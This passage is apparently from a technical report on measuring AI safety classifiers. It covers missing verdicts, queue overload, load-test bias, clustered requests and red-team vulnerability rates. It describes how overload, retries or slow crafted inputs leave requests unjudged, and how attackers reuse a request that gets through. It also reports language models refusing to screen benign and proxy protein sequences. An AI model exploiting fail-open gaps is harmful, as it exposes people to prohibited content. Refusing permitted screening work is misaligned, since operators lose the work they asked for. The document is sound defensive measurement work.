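A system that fails open has *a* = 1, and one that fails closed has *a* = 0. If a system fails open for some causes and closed for others, *a* lies in between. An operator who logs what happened to each request can calculate *a* and doesn't need bounds.

Bounds are necessary for a different question, which is how often the classifier would miss prohibited requests if it judged all of them. An operator might ask this before paying for more capacity. In this case, *a* is the share of unjudged requests that the classifier would have allowed, which nobody observed. It could be anything from 0 to 1, so

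(1 − *q*)*m* ≤ true miss rate ≤ (1 − *q*)*m* + *q*.

If half of the requests receive no verdict (*q* = 50%) and the classifier misses 10% of the others (*m* = 10%), the true miss rate is between 5% and 55%. Dropping the unjudged requests means assuming that the classifier would have missed the same share of them as of the others (*a* = *m*). That is plausible if a random network fault caused the missing verdicts, but not if attackers did.

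The range is *q* wide. Collecting more requests with the same share unjudged would narrow a confidence interval, but not this range. The same formula applies to legitimate requests. Only 0.15% of those went unjudged, so the false positive rate is between 0.05% and 0.20%.

The operator also has to estimate *q*, because the log doesn't record which of the 2,000 unjudged requests are prohibited. If reviewers read none of them, any number from zero to 2,000 could be prohibited, and the bounds widen to 2% and 82%. Reading 200 at random takes under two hours, at thirty seconds each. If 50 of those are prohibited, the exact 95% interval for the total is about 380 to 630. Reading all 2,000 takes about 17 hours and removes this uncertainty. Unjudged requests are a good use of reviewers' time, since a quarter of them are prohibited in this example, compared with one in 20,000 allowed requests.

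### Classifying the unjudged requests later

An operator can narrow the bounds by rerunning the classifier on the unjudged requests without a time limit. Suppose it returns a verdict on 400 of the 500 prohibited ones and allows 120 of those. There are now 170 known misses and 100 prohibited requests still unjudged, so the true miss rate is between 17% and 27%. The 10% estimate that came from dropping the unjudged requests is below this range because those requests were harder to classify than the rest.

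A later verdict is useful only if it is a fair substitute for the one the classifier would have given at the time. To get one, the operator needs the same version of the classifier, the same threshold and a stored copy of the full original input, including any earlier turns of the conversation. Microsoft says it doesn't store prompts or completions for content filtering, so its customers would have to keep their own copies.

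Whether a second run produces a verdict depends on why the first one failed. It will usually succeed if an outage or a queue delayed the verdict, but it will probably fail again if something in the request itself caused the failure, such as a file too large to scan. In that case, the request stays in the unjudged share. Language models can also give different verdicts on identical inputs, as Mahaboob Ali and colleagues note. A second run can still estimate the miss rate, but it can't establish what the verdict on a particular request would have been.

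A later verdict doesn't change what the system did. If it failed open, all 500 unjudged prohibited requests got through and its miss rate was still 55%. But the second run would flag 280 of them for investigation.

### When a language model refuses to screen

Mahaboob Ali and colleagues tested several language models on 100 harmless stand-ins for toxins ("toxin proxies") and 100 benign proteins. Claude Opus 4.8 gave no verdict on 71 toxin proxies and 18 benign proteins. Sonnet 5, a smaller model from the same company, declined 57 toxin proxies and 37 benign proteins. For DeepSeek-v4-flash, the team captured no response to 65 queries and recorded them as missing calls rather than refusals. The published rates imply that 31 of these queries involved toxin proxies and 34 involved benign proteins.

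The table applies the three kinds of accounting to each model:

| | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 5 | DeepSeek-v4-flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate, judged only | 62% | 95% | 22% |
| Miss rate, unjudged count as allowed | 89% | 98% | 46% |
| Miss rate, unjudged count as blocked | 18% | 41% | 15% |
| False positive rate, judged only | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| Benign proteins blocked, unjudged count as blocked | 18% | 37% | 46% |

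Opus judged only 29 of the toxin proxies and missed 18 of them, so its 62% miss rate doesn't represent the other 71. Which model looks better also depends on how unjudged sequences are counted. Among judged sequences, DeepSeek misses far fewer toxin proxies than Opus. If the system blocks every unjudged sequence, the two models have similar miss rates, but DeepSeek blocks more than twice as many benign proteins.

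Mahaboob Ali and colleagues consider DeepSeek's result the fairest for comparison because the model answered for nearly equal numbers of toxin proxies and benign proteins. Its response rates for the two classes were therefore similar, but the 31 toxin proxies it left unanswered could still have been harder or easier to classify than the other 69. Its miss rate across all 100 would be 15% if it had caught all 31 and 46% if it had missed them all.

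In a larger run, Opus declined 76% of 482 toxin proxies and 6.6% of 362 benign proteins. Counting refusals as blocks raised its detection rate from 28% to 83%, and the share of benign proteins blocked from 1.5% to 8%. A classifier trained for the task caught 98.8% of the toxin proxies while blocking the same 8% of benign proteins, so Opus was the weaker screener even when its refusals were counted in its favour.

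The larger run also shows why operators should report non-response separately for each class. Opus declined 46% of all test sequences. If only one sequence in 1,000 were hazardous, as in the running example's traffic, the same refusal rates for each class would give an overall non-response rate of 6.7%, even though the model would still decline three quarters of the hazardous sequences.

### Empty labels recorded as "false"

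Missing verdicts from the judge also distort an evaluation. In the benchmark by Indira Saravanan and Fraser, five language models answered harmful questions, and Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each answer "true" if it conveyed the harmful information and "false" if it didn't. About 5% of the 6,920 labels came back empty, and the analysis counted them as "false".

Counting empty labels as "false" gives the lowest rate consistent with the labels. By this count, 24.3% of answers conveyed the harmful information, averaged over all models and conditions. The rate would rise to about 25.6% if the empty labels were dropped and to about 29.3% if they were counted as "true".

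The effect is much larger where harmful answers are rare. When Llama-3.1-8B received random, harmless documents along with the question, one of its 346 answers (0.3%) counted as harmful. If the empty labels were spread evenly, about 17 of those answers had no label, and the rate could be as high as 5.3% if all of them were harmful. The benchmark's broad comparison would still hold under an even spread, since random documents gave an average rate of 1.7% (at most 6.7%), compared with 16.9% for no documents.

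But Indira Saravanan and Fraser don't report how the empty labels were distributed, and there is reason to doubt that they were spread evenly. If the judge returned nothing because it refused to process dangerous material, the empty labels would be concentrated among the most harmful answers, and recording them as "false" would usually be wrong.

The same paper used another model to sort 4,065 refusals by reason and put the 4% with empty labels under "other". The researchers read answers from that category and found that most could count as refusals on safety grounds. A neutral-sounding default label can therefore lower the count of the category being measured.

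## Measuring non-response under heavy load

The non-response rate of 0.2% in the running example could mean that throughout the day one request in 500 fails, or that every request fails for three minutes. A classifier that answers every request at night may leave most unanswered at the evening peak. A non-response rate therefore means little without the load, meaning how fast requests were arriving during the measurement.

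### A queue close to its capacity

Suppose a classifier can process 100 requests a second on average, and the surrounding system waits half a second for each verdict. Requests that arrive while the classifier is busy join a queue. In the simplest standard model of a queue, the time from arrival to verdict follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/(capacity − arrivals). The chance that a request misses the deadline is then

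exp(−(capacity − arrivals) × deadline).

| Arrivals per second | Average time to a verdict | Requests that miss the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.05 seconds | 0.005% |
| 90 | 0.1 seconds | 0.7% |
| 95 | 0.2 seconds | 8% |
| 99 | 1 second | 61% |

Raising arrivals from 80 to 99 requests a second, an increase of less than a quarter, makes a missed deadline about 13,000 times as likely. A classifier's usable capacity is therefore lower than the maximum rate at which it can process requests. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2025) defines capacity as the highest load a system can sustain within a stated latency limit. If the operator in this example tolerates a non-response rate of 0.1%, capacity is 86 requests a second.

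Queueing theorists call this model M/M/1. It assumes that requests arrive independently at a constant average rate, that processing times follow an exponential distribution (here with a mean of 10 milliseconds), and that one server handles requests one at a time in order of arrival. It also assumes that nobody resends a request and that the server still processes requests whose deadline has passed. The formula applies only once the queue has settled, which takes several minutes at 99 arrivals a second. In a one-minute test that starts with an empty queue, only about a third of requests would be late on average, instead of 61%.

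### Where real classifiers depart from the model

Model servers usually process requests in batches, so the time one request takes depends on how many others are present. In *Load Testing for Machine Learning Model Serving Systems at Scale*, Abdelfattah, Tirumalai and colleagues (2026) describe a load-testing tool used at Meta. They report that batching makes latency jump sharply at certain loads as the load increases. An operator can't find these jumps by extrapolating from measurements at lower loads.

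Processing time also depends on input length. In *A Year in LLM Serving*, Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) analysed 6.1 billion requests to one hosting company. Inputs ranged from roughly 100 to 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and models took longer to begin answering longer inputs. Agrawal and colleagues note that an input of 32,000 tokens needs four times as much computation as one of 16,000. Total time in the hosting company's data depended mostly on output length, but a classifier that returns a one-word verdict does most of its computation on the input.

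*LLM Inference Under Bursty Workload Distribution* (2026) and *ServeGen* (2025) both point out that real arrivals are burstier than the model assumes. In *FineServe*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the busiest 5% of seconds carried between about 9.5% and 18% of an hour's requests, depending on the type of model and the time of day. If the queue in the example averaged 50 arrivals a second over the hour, it would average about 95 to 180 a second in the busiest seconds. Applying the formula to the hourly average would predict practically no missed deadlines.

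Retries can turn a heavy load into an overload. At 95 arrivals a second, almost eight requests a second miss the deadline. If each sender retries once, arrivals rise to nearly 103 a second, more than the classifier can process, so the queue grows without limit. In this example, retries make the queue unstable above about 90 new requests a second. Even at 80, a brief surge that made every request late would double arrivals to 160, and retries would keep the classifier overloaded after the surge had passed.

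### Why a daily average misleads

Suppose the classifier receives 99 requests a second for one hour and 80 a second for the other 23. The formula gives these totals:

| Period | Requests | Missed deadlines | Non-response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 hours at 80 a second | 6,624,000 | 300 | 0.005% |
| 1 hour at 99 a second | 356,400 | 216,000 | 61% |
| Whole day | 6,980,400 | 216,000 | 3.1% |

The daily rate of about 3% doesn't describe any hour of the day. A steady 93 arrivals a second would produce the same daily rate, but the operator would need more capacity all day instead of for one hour. The daily rate also depends on when legitimate users are active, because they send most of the requests. If prohibited requests arrive mainly in the busy hour, most of them get no verdict, which is especially serious if the system fails open.

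An operator should therefore publish the non-response rate by load level and by time window alongside the daily mean. One way is to divide the day into one-minute windows, record the number of requests that arrive and the non-response rate in each, and group the windows by arrivals. The operator has to measure load by arrivals rather than verdicts returned, because the classifier in the example can't sustain more than 100 verdicts a second however many requests are waiting.

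Measuring non-response requires a chart by time as well as a table by load, because a queue outlasts the surge that caused it. If a classifier can handle 100 requests a second, and arrivals rise to 120 a second for one minute and then fall to 80, the surge leaves about 1,200 requests waiting. The classifier needs another minute to clear them. Nearly all the requests that arrive in that second minute are late, so a table by load would wrongly suggest that 80 arrivals a second overload the classifier. A chart by time shows that these failures followed a surge.

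Operators also need to look for busy periods in their own logs. Nixon and colleagues found that traffic rose on weekday afternoons and evenings (Universal Time) and fell at night and on weekends, but Zhang and colleagues found no pronounced daily cycle in request volume on a platform with customers around the world.

### Load generators that wait for answers

Ordinary traffic may never reach the loads an attacker could create, so operators test with a load generator, a program that sends artificial requests. Schroeder, Wierman and Harchol-Balter (2006), in *Open Versus Closed*, distinguish two designs. An open generator sends requests on its own schedule, whether or not the system has answered earlier ones. A closed generator simulates a fixed number of users, who each wait for an answer, and may then pause, before sending another request.

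A closed generator limits the queue it is supposed to test. With 20 simulated users, the system can never hold more than 20 requests. The example classifier clears 20 requests in about 0.2 seconds, so fewer than one request in a million would miss the half-second deadline, even at full capacity. In experiments with web servers and databases, Schroeder and colleagues found that response times at the same high load could be orders of magnitude shorter in closed tests than in open ones. When processing times varied widely, the gap remained large even with 1,000 simulated users.

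A closed generator also leaves out most of the requests that a stall would have delayed, a problem that software engineer Gil Tene named coordinated omission. Suppose a generator sends 100 requests a second, one after another, for 100 seconds, and the classifier freezes for ten of those seconds. The generator waits for its one outstanding request before sending more, so it records one slow request in about 9,000. Real users would have kept sending requests. With steady arrivals of 100 a second and a one-second deadline, every request sent in the first nine seconds of the freeze would have missed the deadline, which is 900 of 10,000 requests, or 9%.

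Even 9% is too low unless the classifier clears the waiting requests instantly when it recovers. If it can process 200 requests a second, the queue takes another ten seconds to clear, and 18% miss the deadline.

The same flaw can reverse a comparison between two systems. High Scalability's *Your Load Generator is Probably Lying to You*, a summary of a talk by Tene, describes a system that answers each request in one millisecond for 100 seconds and then freezes for another 100. A closed generator records an average of about 11 milliseconds, while real users would have waited 25 seconds on average. If engineers improve the system so that it answers in five milliseconds instead of freezing, the recorded 99.99th percentile worsens from one millisecond to about five.

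A common remedy is to measure each response from the moment the generator should have sent the request, as *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends. This counts the waiting time but does not fully reproduce open traffic. In *Coordinated Omission in NoSQL Database Benchmarking*, Friedrich, Wingerath and Ritter (2017) simulated a one-second stall and found that the corrected response times were longer than those from an open generator. This was because the delayed requests had queued inside the corrected generator, which then sent them all at once. The correction can therefore overstate non-response.

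Researchers disagree about whether load tests of language models should be open or closed. Upadhyaya and Mishra (2026), in *LLMRunner*, favour closed tests because people in a chat read each reply before they write again. Chandrasekar and Kramberger (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Systemic Measurement Bias in Production LLM Inference Benchmarks*, object that fixing the number of simultaneous requests, as closed tests do, hides how a system degrades. They also disagree about current practice. Upadhyaya and Mishra call open tests the most common kind, while Chandrasekar and Kramberger say that many newer tools have moved to a fixed number of simultaneous requests.

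Schroeder and colleagues offer a compromise, the partly open generator, in which new users arrive on a schedule but each waits for an answer before sending another request during a visit. They found that it behaves like an open generator if users make about five requests or fewer per visit, and like a closed one at ten or more. A partly open generator suits the legitimate users of a chatbot. Someone trying to exhaust the classifier has no reason to wait for answers, so an open generator should produce the adversarial traffic.

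Results from Meta also favour open generation. Abdelfattah and colleagues estimated the capacity of 14 models with an average error of 5.2%, which rose to 18.7% when they turned open generation off. They measured capacity instead of non-response, but their models had fixed-size outputs, as most classifiers do.

### Planning a load test

The test should start at ordinary load and increase it in steps until the classifier can no longer keep up, with smaller steps near capacity. Replaying the arrival times from a busy period preserves the bursts in real traffic. At least one test should include a sudden surge and continue until the queue has cleared, since many of the requests that are answered late arrive after the surge.

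The operator must also check that the generator sends the planned load. Chandrasekar and Kramberger set two common tools to send 1,000 requests a second, but they sent only 146 and 443. In the same trial, such tools added between 8 milliseconds and 58 seconds of delay, even though the simulated server answered almost instantly. With a half-second deadline, the longer delays would count as non-responses even if the classifier was working perfectly. The researchers were promoting a rival tool, but anyone can check for this problem by comparing the planned and actual sending times.

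A test has to vary the processing time per request as well as the number of requests, because attackers can craft inputs that take a classifier longer than usual to process. The mix of inputs should first match the lengths in real traffic, and later mixes should include more slow inputs. Suppose arrivals stay at 80 a second, but 5% of requests take 50 milliseconds instead of 10. The average processing time rises to 12 milliseconds, which lowers capacity to 83 requests a second, and the formula gives a non-response rate of 19% instead of 0.005%. The true rate would be higher still, because more varied processing times lengthen the queue. A monitor that only counts requests would show no change in load, so the operator should also log input tokens or processing time per second.

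The denial-of-service rate is the non-response rate among legitimate requests, so every run needs a background of them. The adversarial requests add to the load but aren't counted in the rate. Recorded traffic makes a better background than synthetic traffic. When Abdelfattah and colleagues replaced recorded requests with synthetic ones, their average error rose from 5.2% to 31.6%. Replaying the same recording without the adversarial requests shows how many deadlines the classifier would have missed anyway.

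The test should use the production system's deadline. If the generator records when each verdict arrives, even after the deadline, a single test gives the non-response rate for several deadlines. However, a longer deadline can change how users retry, so the operator should confirm the chosen deadline in a separate run.

Abdelfattah and colleagues also found that a model's performance in its first two to five minutes differs substantially from its later performance, and they exclude this warm-up period. An operator who adds servers during a surge should measure the warm-up period separately, because the new servers will still be warming up when they are most needed.

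### Repeated runs

A ten-minute run at 95 arrivals a second contains 57,000 requests, but they are far from independent because they share a queue. When the queue is long, hundreds of consecutive requests can miss the deadline together. The unit of replication should therefore be the run. If *R* runs give non-response rates with a mean of x̄ and a standard deviation of *s*, the interval is

x̄ ± *t* × *s*/√*R*,

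where *t* comes from Student's *t* distribution with *R* − 1 degrees of freedom and is 2.26 for a 95% interval from ten runs.

Suppose ten runs give rates of 4.1%, 5.6%, 12.9%, 7.3%, 3.8%, 9.4%, 16.2%, 6.0%, 8.8% and 7.5%. This spread is typical of the example queue at this load. The mean is 8.2% and the standard deviation is 3.9 percentage points, so the interval runs from 5.4% to 10.9%. An analyst who treated all 570,000 requests as independent would report 8.1% to 8.2%, an interval about 40 times too narrow.

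Real runs also differ because the system changes. Abdelfattah and colleagues repeated their test ten times on each of four models, and their estimates of capacity varied by 2.9% on the same hardware. If the example classifier's true capacity varied that much, its non-response rate at 95 arrivals a second would be 35% in a run with capacity 2.9% below average and 2% in a run with capacity 2.9% above average. The operator should spread the runs over different days and machines, because ten runs on one machine in one afternoon may share unusual conditions.

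Four arrival rates and three input mixes make 12 combinations. Running each combination ten times, with five minutes of warm-up and ten minutes of measurement per run, takes 30 hours. An operator with less time can drop the combinations with arrival rates far below capacity, but should still run each remaining combination several times.

At light loads, every run may finish without a missed deadline. The standard deviation and the width of the interval are then both zero. The exact binomial limit still works if the analyst counts runs instead of requests. Ten runs without a missed deadline show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than 26% of runs at that load would contain one.

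## Requests that are not independent

The binomial formulas assume that every request has the same probability of failure and that one failure does not change the chance of another. In real traffic, failures come in groups. An account whose request gets through may send dozens of variants of it, many people may paste in the same template, and an outage can affect every request sent in the same minute.

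Suppose a single outage caused all 2,000 missing verdicts in the running example. The binomial interval for the non-response rate is 0.19% to 0.21%. But one outage in a day is compatible with a long-run average of anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6 outages a day. If every outage causes about 2,000 missing verdicts, the long-run non-response rate could be anywhere from 0.005% to 1.1%.

Total counts don't show whether requests are independent. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues note that nobody can correct for dependence from these counts alone, so an analyst has to know which account, template or minute each failure came from.

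### The design effect

Statisticians call a group of requests that tend to fail or succeed together a cluster. Take a sample of *n* requests from several accounts, with *m* from each, and score each request 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't. Every score has the same variance, σ² = *p*(1 − *p*). Let ρ be the correlation between two scores from the same account, so that their covariance is ρσ². The variance of one account's total is the sum of *m* variances and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances:

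*m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ² = *m*σ²[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

If the accounts are independent of each other, their variances add up. Dividing the sum by *n*² gives the variance of the estimated failure rate:

(σ²/*n*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

The first factor is the variance for independent requests. The second, called the design effect, is the amount by which clustering multiplies that variance, and dividing *n* by it gives the effective sample size. For 10,000 requests from 200 accounts, with 50 from each and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2, or 10.8. The effective sample size is about 930, and the interval is 3.3 times as wide as the one from the binomial formula.

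A correlation of 0.2 between requests from the same account has a large effect when failures are rare. If one request from an account fails, the chance that another also fails is *p* + ρ(1 − *p*), where *p* is the overall failure rate and ρ is the correlation. With an overall failure rate of 0.1%, that chance is about 20%.

Labelling more requests from the same accounts barely increases the effective sample size. Labelling 100 requests from each account instead of 50 raises it only to about 960, and it can never exceed the number of accounts divided by ρ, which is 1,000 here. Spreading the original 10,000 labels over 1,000 accounts would raise it to about 3,600.

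Unequal clusters make the loss worse, because the number of covariances grows with the square of an account's size. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives the design effect as

1 + [(CV² + 1)*m̄* − 1]ρ,

where *m̄* is the average cluster size and CV is the standard deviation of cluster size divided by that average. Suppose ten of the 200 accounts send 810 requests each and the other 190 send ten each. The average is still 50, but the design effect rises to 132 and the effective sample size falls to 76. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* recommends using the average size in the simpler formula only if sizes vary little, and the largest size as a cautious alternative. Here the average would overstate the effective sample size twelvefold, while the largest size gives 61.

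If reviewers label a simple random sample of a day's requests, the ordinary interval for that day's failure rate is valid without this correction, however clustered the failures are. When Anglin drew 1,200 texts at random from a whole simulated population, without choosing people first, unadjusted intervals had about 95% coverage. Clustering matters if the operator samples accounts, or wants to draw conclusions about other users or next month's traffic, because the accounts are then themselves a sample.

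### Intervals for clustered data

Anglin also tested samples drawn by choosing people first and then some of their texts. The simulated population had 2,000 people with 60 texts each. The classifier was right on 90% of texts, but its accuracy varied between people with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, which gives a correlation of about 0.1 between results on texts from the same person. Each sample contained 5 to 50 people, with an average of either three or 30 texts per person. With an average of 30, an Agresti-Coull interval that ignored the clustering contained the true accuracy only about 65% of the time.

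Using the effective sample size in place of *n* removes most of the error. The rest arises because the analyst must estimate the variation between people from only a few people. Student's *t* distribution allows for this, so the second adjustment multiplies the effective sample size by (*z*/*t*)², where *t* has one fewer degree of freedom than there are people. This reduces the effective sample size by 12% with 20 people and by half with five. For 20 people with 30 texts each, coverage was 93.0% with the first adjustment alone and 94.7% with both.

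For F1, the analyst again needs a bootstrap. A cluster bootstrap draws people with replacement and keeps all the texts of each person it draws. A hierarchical bootstrap also redraws the texts within each person. Anglin regularised both by adding an imaginary person with one success and one failure. With 20 people and 30 texts each, coverage was 91.7% for the cluster version and 94.7% for the hierarchical one. With three texts each, the cluster version's coverage stayed close to 95%, while the hierarchical version's was consistently above 95% because its intervals were wider than necessary.

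The likely reason is that a person's observed accuracy already includes the luck of which texts were in the sample, and redrawing the texts adds that luck a second time. In Anglin's population, this should widen the interval by about 10% with 30 texts each and 22% with three. The interval from a cluster bootstrap of 20 people needs to be about 10% wider because the method ignores the degrees of freedom, so the two errors cancel at 30 texts each. Anglin recommends the regularised cluster bootstrap when people contribute only a few texts. When they contribute more, Anglin recommends the doubly adjusted formulas where possible and the regularised hierarchical bootstrap otherwise.

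These simulations used only one error rate, 10%, and one level of correlation. When failures are rarer, ρ is hard to estimate because the estimate depends on whether a handful of failures came from the same accounts.

Statisticians also disagree about which interval to use. Korn and Graubard, in *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts* (1998), proposed putting the adjusted effective sample size into the Clopper-Pearson formula. If ten of 10,000 requests fail, with the requests split equally among 200 accounts, this changes the interval from 0.05%–0.18% to 0.002%–0.59%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, objects that the Clopper-Pearson interval requires a whole number of independent trials, which an effective sample size is not. Kaur prefers methods that model the dependence directly, such as the beta-binomial,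 which gives each cluster its own failure rate. The adjusted interval does lose its coverage guarantee, as Kaur's objection implies. But fitting a beta-binomial model requires estimating ρ from the same few failures, and Korn and Graubard's method has performed well in simulations, according to Ashley, Lee and Barden, in *Confidence Intervals for Proportion Estimates in Complex Samples for Performance Audits*.

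If the individual results are missing, the analyst can use the number of clusters as the sample size. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports rates for 670 answers to 52 prompts. The researchers had not kept the individual judgments, so they calculated a Wilson interval with a sample size of 52, which amounts to assuming that all the answers to a prompt succeed or fail together.

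Requests can also belong to two kinds of cluster at once. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) used a hierarchical bootstrap that resampled 53 "runners" and then the cases within each. The paper acknowledges that this method leaves out the dependence that arises because runners share cases. In live traffic, an operator who clusters by account would similarly miss the dependence between hundreds of accounts that use one template. Kaur calculates a design effect of 3.4 for 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1.

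### No failures in a few clusters

The adjustment cannot be calculated when the sample contains no failures. The estimated rate and its estimated variance are then both zero, so the effective sample size is zero divided by zero. Ashley and colleagues, statisticians at the US Government Accountability Office, explain that the Korn-Graubard method then uses the full sample size, as if there were no clustering.

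Korn and Graubard give an example of how badly the rule of three can mislead when units are clustered. A population is divided into clusters of 100 units. Every unit is positive in 10% of the clusters, and none is positive in the rest. An analyst who samples ten whole clusters has a 35% chance of seeing no positives among 1,000 units. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 0.3%, although the true rate is 10%.

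Counting clusters avoids this mistake, just as counting runs does in a load test. Ten clusters without a positive give an upper limit of 26%, which is wide but correct. For 10,000 requests from 200 equal accounts without a failure, the limit depends on what the analyst is willing to assume:

| Assumption | Sample size used | Upper 95% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Requests are independent | 10,000 | 0.03% |
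| Correlation is 0.2, from earlier data | 930 | 0.32% |
| Nothing about the correlation | 200 | 1.5% |

If the accounts are a random sample and contribute equally, the last row is safe, because the share of requests that fail can't exceed the share of accounts with at least one failure. The middle row's accuracy depends on the earlier data, which may not describe a new kind of attack.

### Vulnerabilities found by red-teamers

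Developers often hire red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Cunningham and colleagues report such tests of four classifier systems, including the final design, whose production flag rate was 0.05%. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when an attack got answers to more than five of eight prohibited questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

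Because vulnerabilities are very rare compared with queries, their number approximately follows a Poisson distribution if they occur independently at a constant rate. The exact limits work like Clopper-Pearson limits, with Poisson probabilities in place of binomial ones. Dividing by the number of queries gives these rates:

| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per thousand | 95% interval |
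|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.0100 to 0.0320 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0011 to 0.0320 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0029 to 0.0205 |
| Production grade | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.0281 |

All four intervals overlap, but this doesn't rule out a real difference, so a direct comparison needs its own test. Red-teamers found 15 vulnerabilities in the first two systems, 13 of them in the last-generation system, which received 75.5% of the two systems' queries. If both systems had the same underlying rate, each vulnerability would have had a 75.5% chance of being in the last-generation system. The chance of finding 13 or more of the 15 there would be about 0.25, so this split would not be unusual. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 0.5 to 19.

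Even the comparison between the highest and lowest rates, 13 against 1, gives a one-sided probability of 0.15. The three newer systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and comparing that pooled rate with the last generation's gives a probability of 0.045. This is some evidence of improvement, but it is weaker if the analyst decided to pool the systems after seeing the counts. The data are not enough to rank the three newer systems. A study would need about 1.7 million queries per system to have an 80% chance of detecting a true twofold difference like the one between the first two.

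All these calculations treat the queries as independent. This assumption is generous because a red-teamer learns from each reply, and one discovery may lead to several related ones. Kaur argues that each campaign should count as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred probes, each based on the last. The sample size would then be the number of independent campaigns, which Cunningham and colleagues do not report.

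The tests also differed in ways that no formula can correct. For the last two systems, the team replaced four of the eight questions, gave red-teamers sample questions with scoring guides, and changed the bounties to favour attacks that worked on every question. It also replaced limited API credits with free access. People who pay nothing per query may send more queries for each idea, which would lower the rate per thousand even if the classifier had not changed. The sample questions could have raised the rate by making attacks more successful. The count for the two-stage cascade excludes attacks by experts outside the bounty programme, who found ways to get answers to all the questions.

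The denominator of the vulnerability rate also depends on the classifier. The team counted only queries from users whom the classifier refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude people who weren't really red-teaming. A stricter classifier puts more users above that threshold, and their additional queries lower its vulnerability rate.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them validly. They give the example of judging one medical treatment by three-year survival and another by two-year survival, a mismatch that a larger sample would not fix. New questions change what counts as success, and new bounties change who attacks and how hard they try. The first two systems make the fairest comparison because the team tested them under the same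 protocol, although they guarded different language models. The test could not distinguish these two systems. The ranking therefore accurately records four testing campaigns, in which the production system had the lowest rate, but it is weak evidence that the same order would hold in a repeat with the same people, rewards and questions.

### One attack sent 10,000 times

Suppose an attacker finds one prohibited request that the classifier allows and sends it 10,000 times on the day in the running example. The classifier also judged 500 other prohibited requests and missed 50. The miss rate is 96% (10,050 out of 10,500) if every copy is counted, but 10.2% (51 out of 501) if the repeated request is counted once.

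An operator measuring exposure, meaning how much prohibited traffic got through, counts all 10,000 copies, while one measuring discovery counts a single failure, because the attacker found one weakness and one repair would stop every copy. The red-team figures are counted the second way.

The harm from 10,000 related requests can be about the same as the harm from one, or it can grow with each request. If the requests all extract the same dangerous instructions, the attacker has them after the first reply, and the other 9,999 replies add almost nothing. If each request sends a threat to a different person, there are 10,000 victims.

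The 96% is correct for that day's exposure but is weak evidence about any other day. The binomial interval around it, 95.3% to 96.1%, looks very precise, but if all 10,000 copies get the same verdict and the other 500 requests come from different people, the design effect reduces the sample of 10,500 to an effective size of 1.1.

Kaur examined the published safety results for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, which show a milder form of this problem. The model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts, a rate of 1.2% with an exact interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and on one of the four prompts only about half of the responses were worse than a refusal. Users receive individual responses, and the published count is not enough to calculate the rate per response.

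Repetition can also make a classifier look better. If the attacker sends 10,000 prohibited variants that the classifier blocks, and then one that it allows, the miss rate falls from 10% to 0.5%, even though the attacker succeeded. Counting by campaign would record one success in one attempt. The operator would then have to recognise which requests belong to the same campaign, which is difficult if the attacker spreads them over many accounts.

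## Attackers who adapt and rates that change

The classifier in the running example missed 10% of the prohibited requests it judged. An operator who expects it to miss about 10% tomorrow assumes that the labelled sample represents past traffic, that future traffic will resemble past traffic, and that attackers do not learn from the classifier's verdicts.

### From a measured rate to tomorrow's rate

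Samples often misrepresent past traffic because reviewers read a skewed selection of requests or mislabel some of them. The operator can reduce both problems with the random sampling and seeded cases described in earlier sections.

The operator has much less control over whether future traffic will resemble the past because, as Berlin points out, attacks change quickly. But traffic can change a great deal without affecting the error rate. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, call such shifts benign and argue that a monitor should ignore them. If a news story doubles the number of requests on a topic that the classifier handles as well as any other, yesterday's miss rate still holds. The forecast depends on whether easy and hard prohibited requests keep arriving in the same proportions.

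Attackers learn from verdicts, because they can see from every block or answer what works. Suppose a tenth of prohibited requests come from attackers who have found a request that gets through and keep sending it, while the classifier still misses 10% of the rest. The overall miss rate is then 19%. The forecast may hold up better than this example suggests, because some people give up after one block and the operator can repair weaknesses once reviewers find them. The operator can also check for learning by comparing the miss rate on each account's first prohibited request with the rate on its later ones. A much higher rate on later requests would make the overall average a poor forecast. Equal rates would be only weak evidence that attackers aren't learning, because an experienced attacker can open a new account, and their next prohibited request would then count as a first one.

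### Average, class and worst-case rates

The 10% is an average over the 500 prohibited requests that happened to arrive. Suppose the classifier missed 8 of the 400 that were undisguised, 24 of the 80 that used attacks the operator already knew, and 18 of the 20 that used new attacks. The table gives the miss rate for each kind of request and the overall miss rate under three assumptions about the mix.

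| Class | Miss rate (exact 95% interval) | Share on the example day | Share in a quiet month | Share in an organised campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised | 2% (0.9% to 3.9%) | 80% | 95% | 40% |
| Known attacks | 30% (20% to 41%) | 16% | 4% | 40% |
| New attacks | 90% (68% to 99%) | 4% | 1% | 20% |
| **Average miss rate** | | **10%** | **4%** | **31%** |

The average ranges from 4% to 31% although the rate for each class stays the same. A change in the mix can also hide an improvement. If an update cut the three class rates to 1%, 20% and 80% just as the campaign began, the average would still rise from 10% to 24%, and the operator might withdraw an update that had helped with every class.

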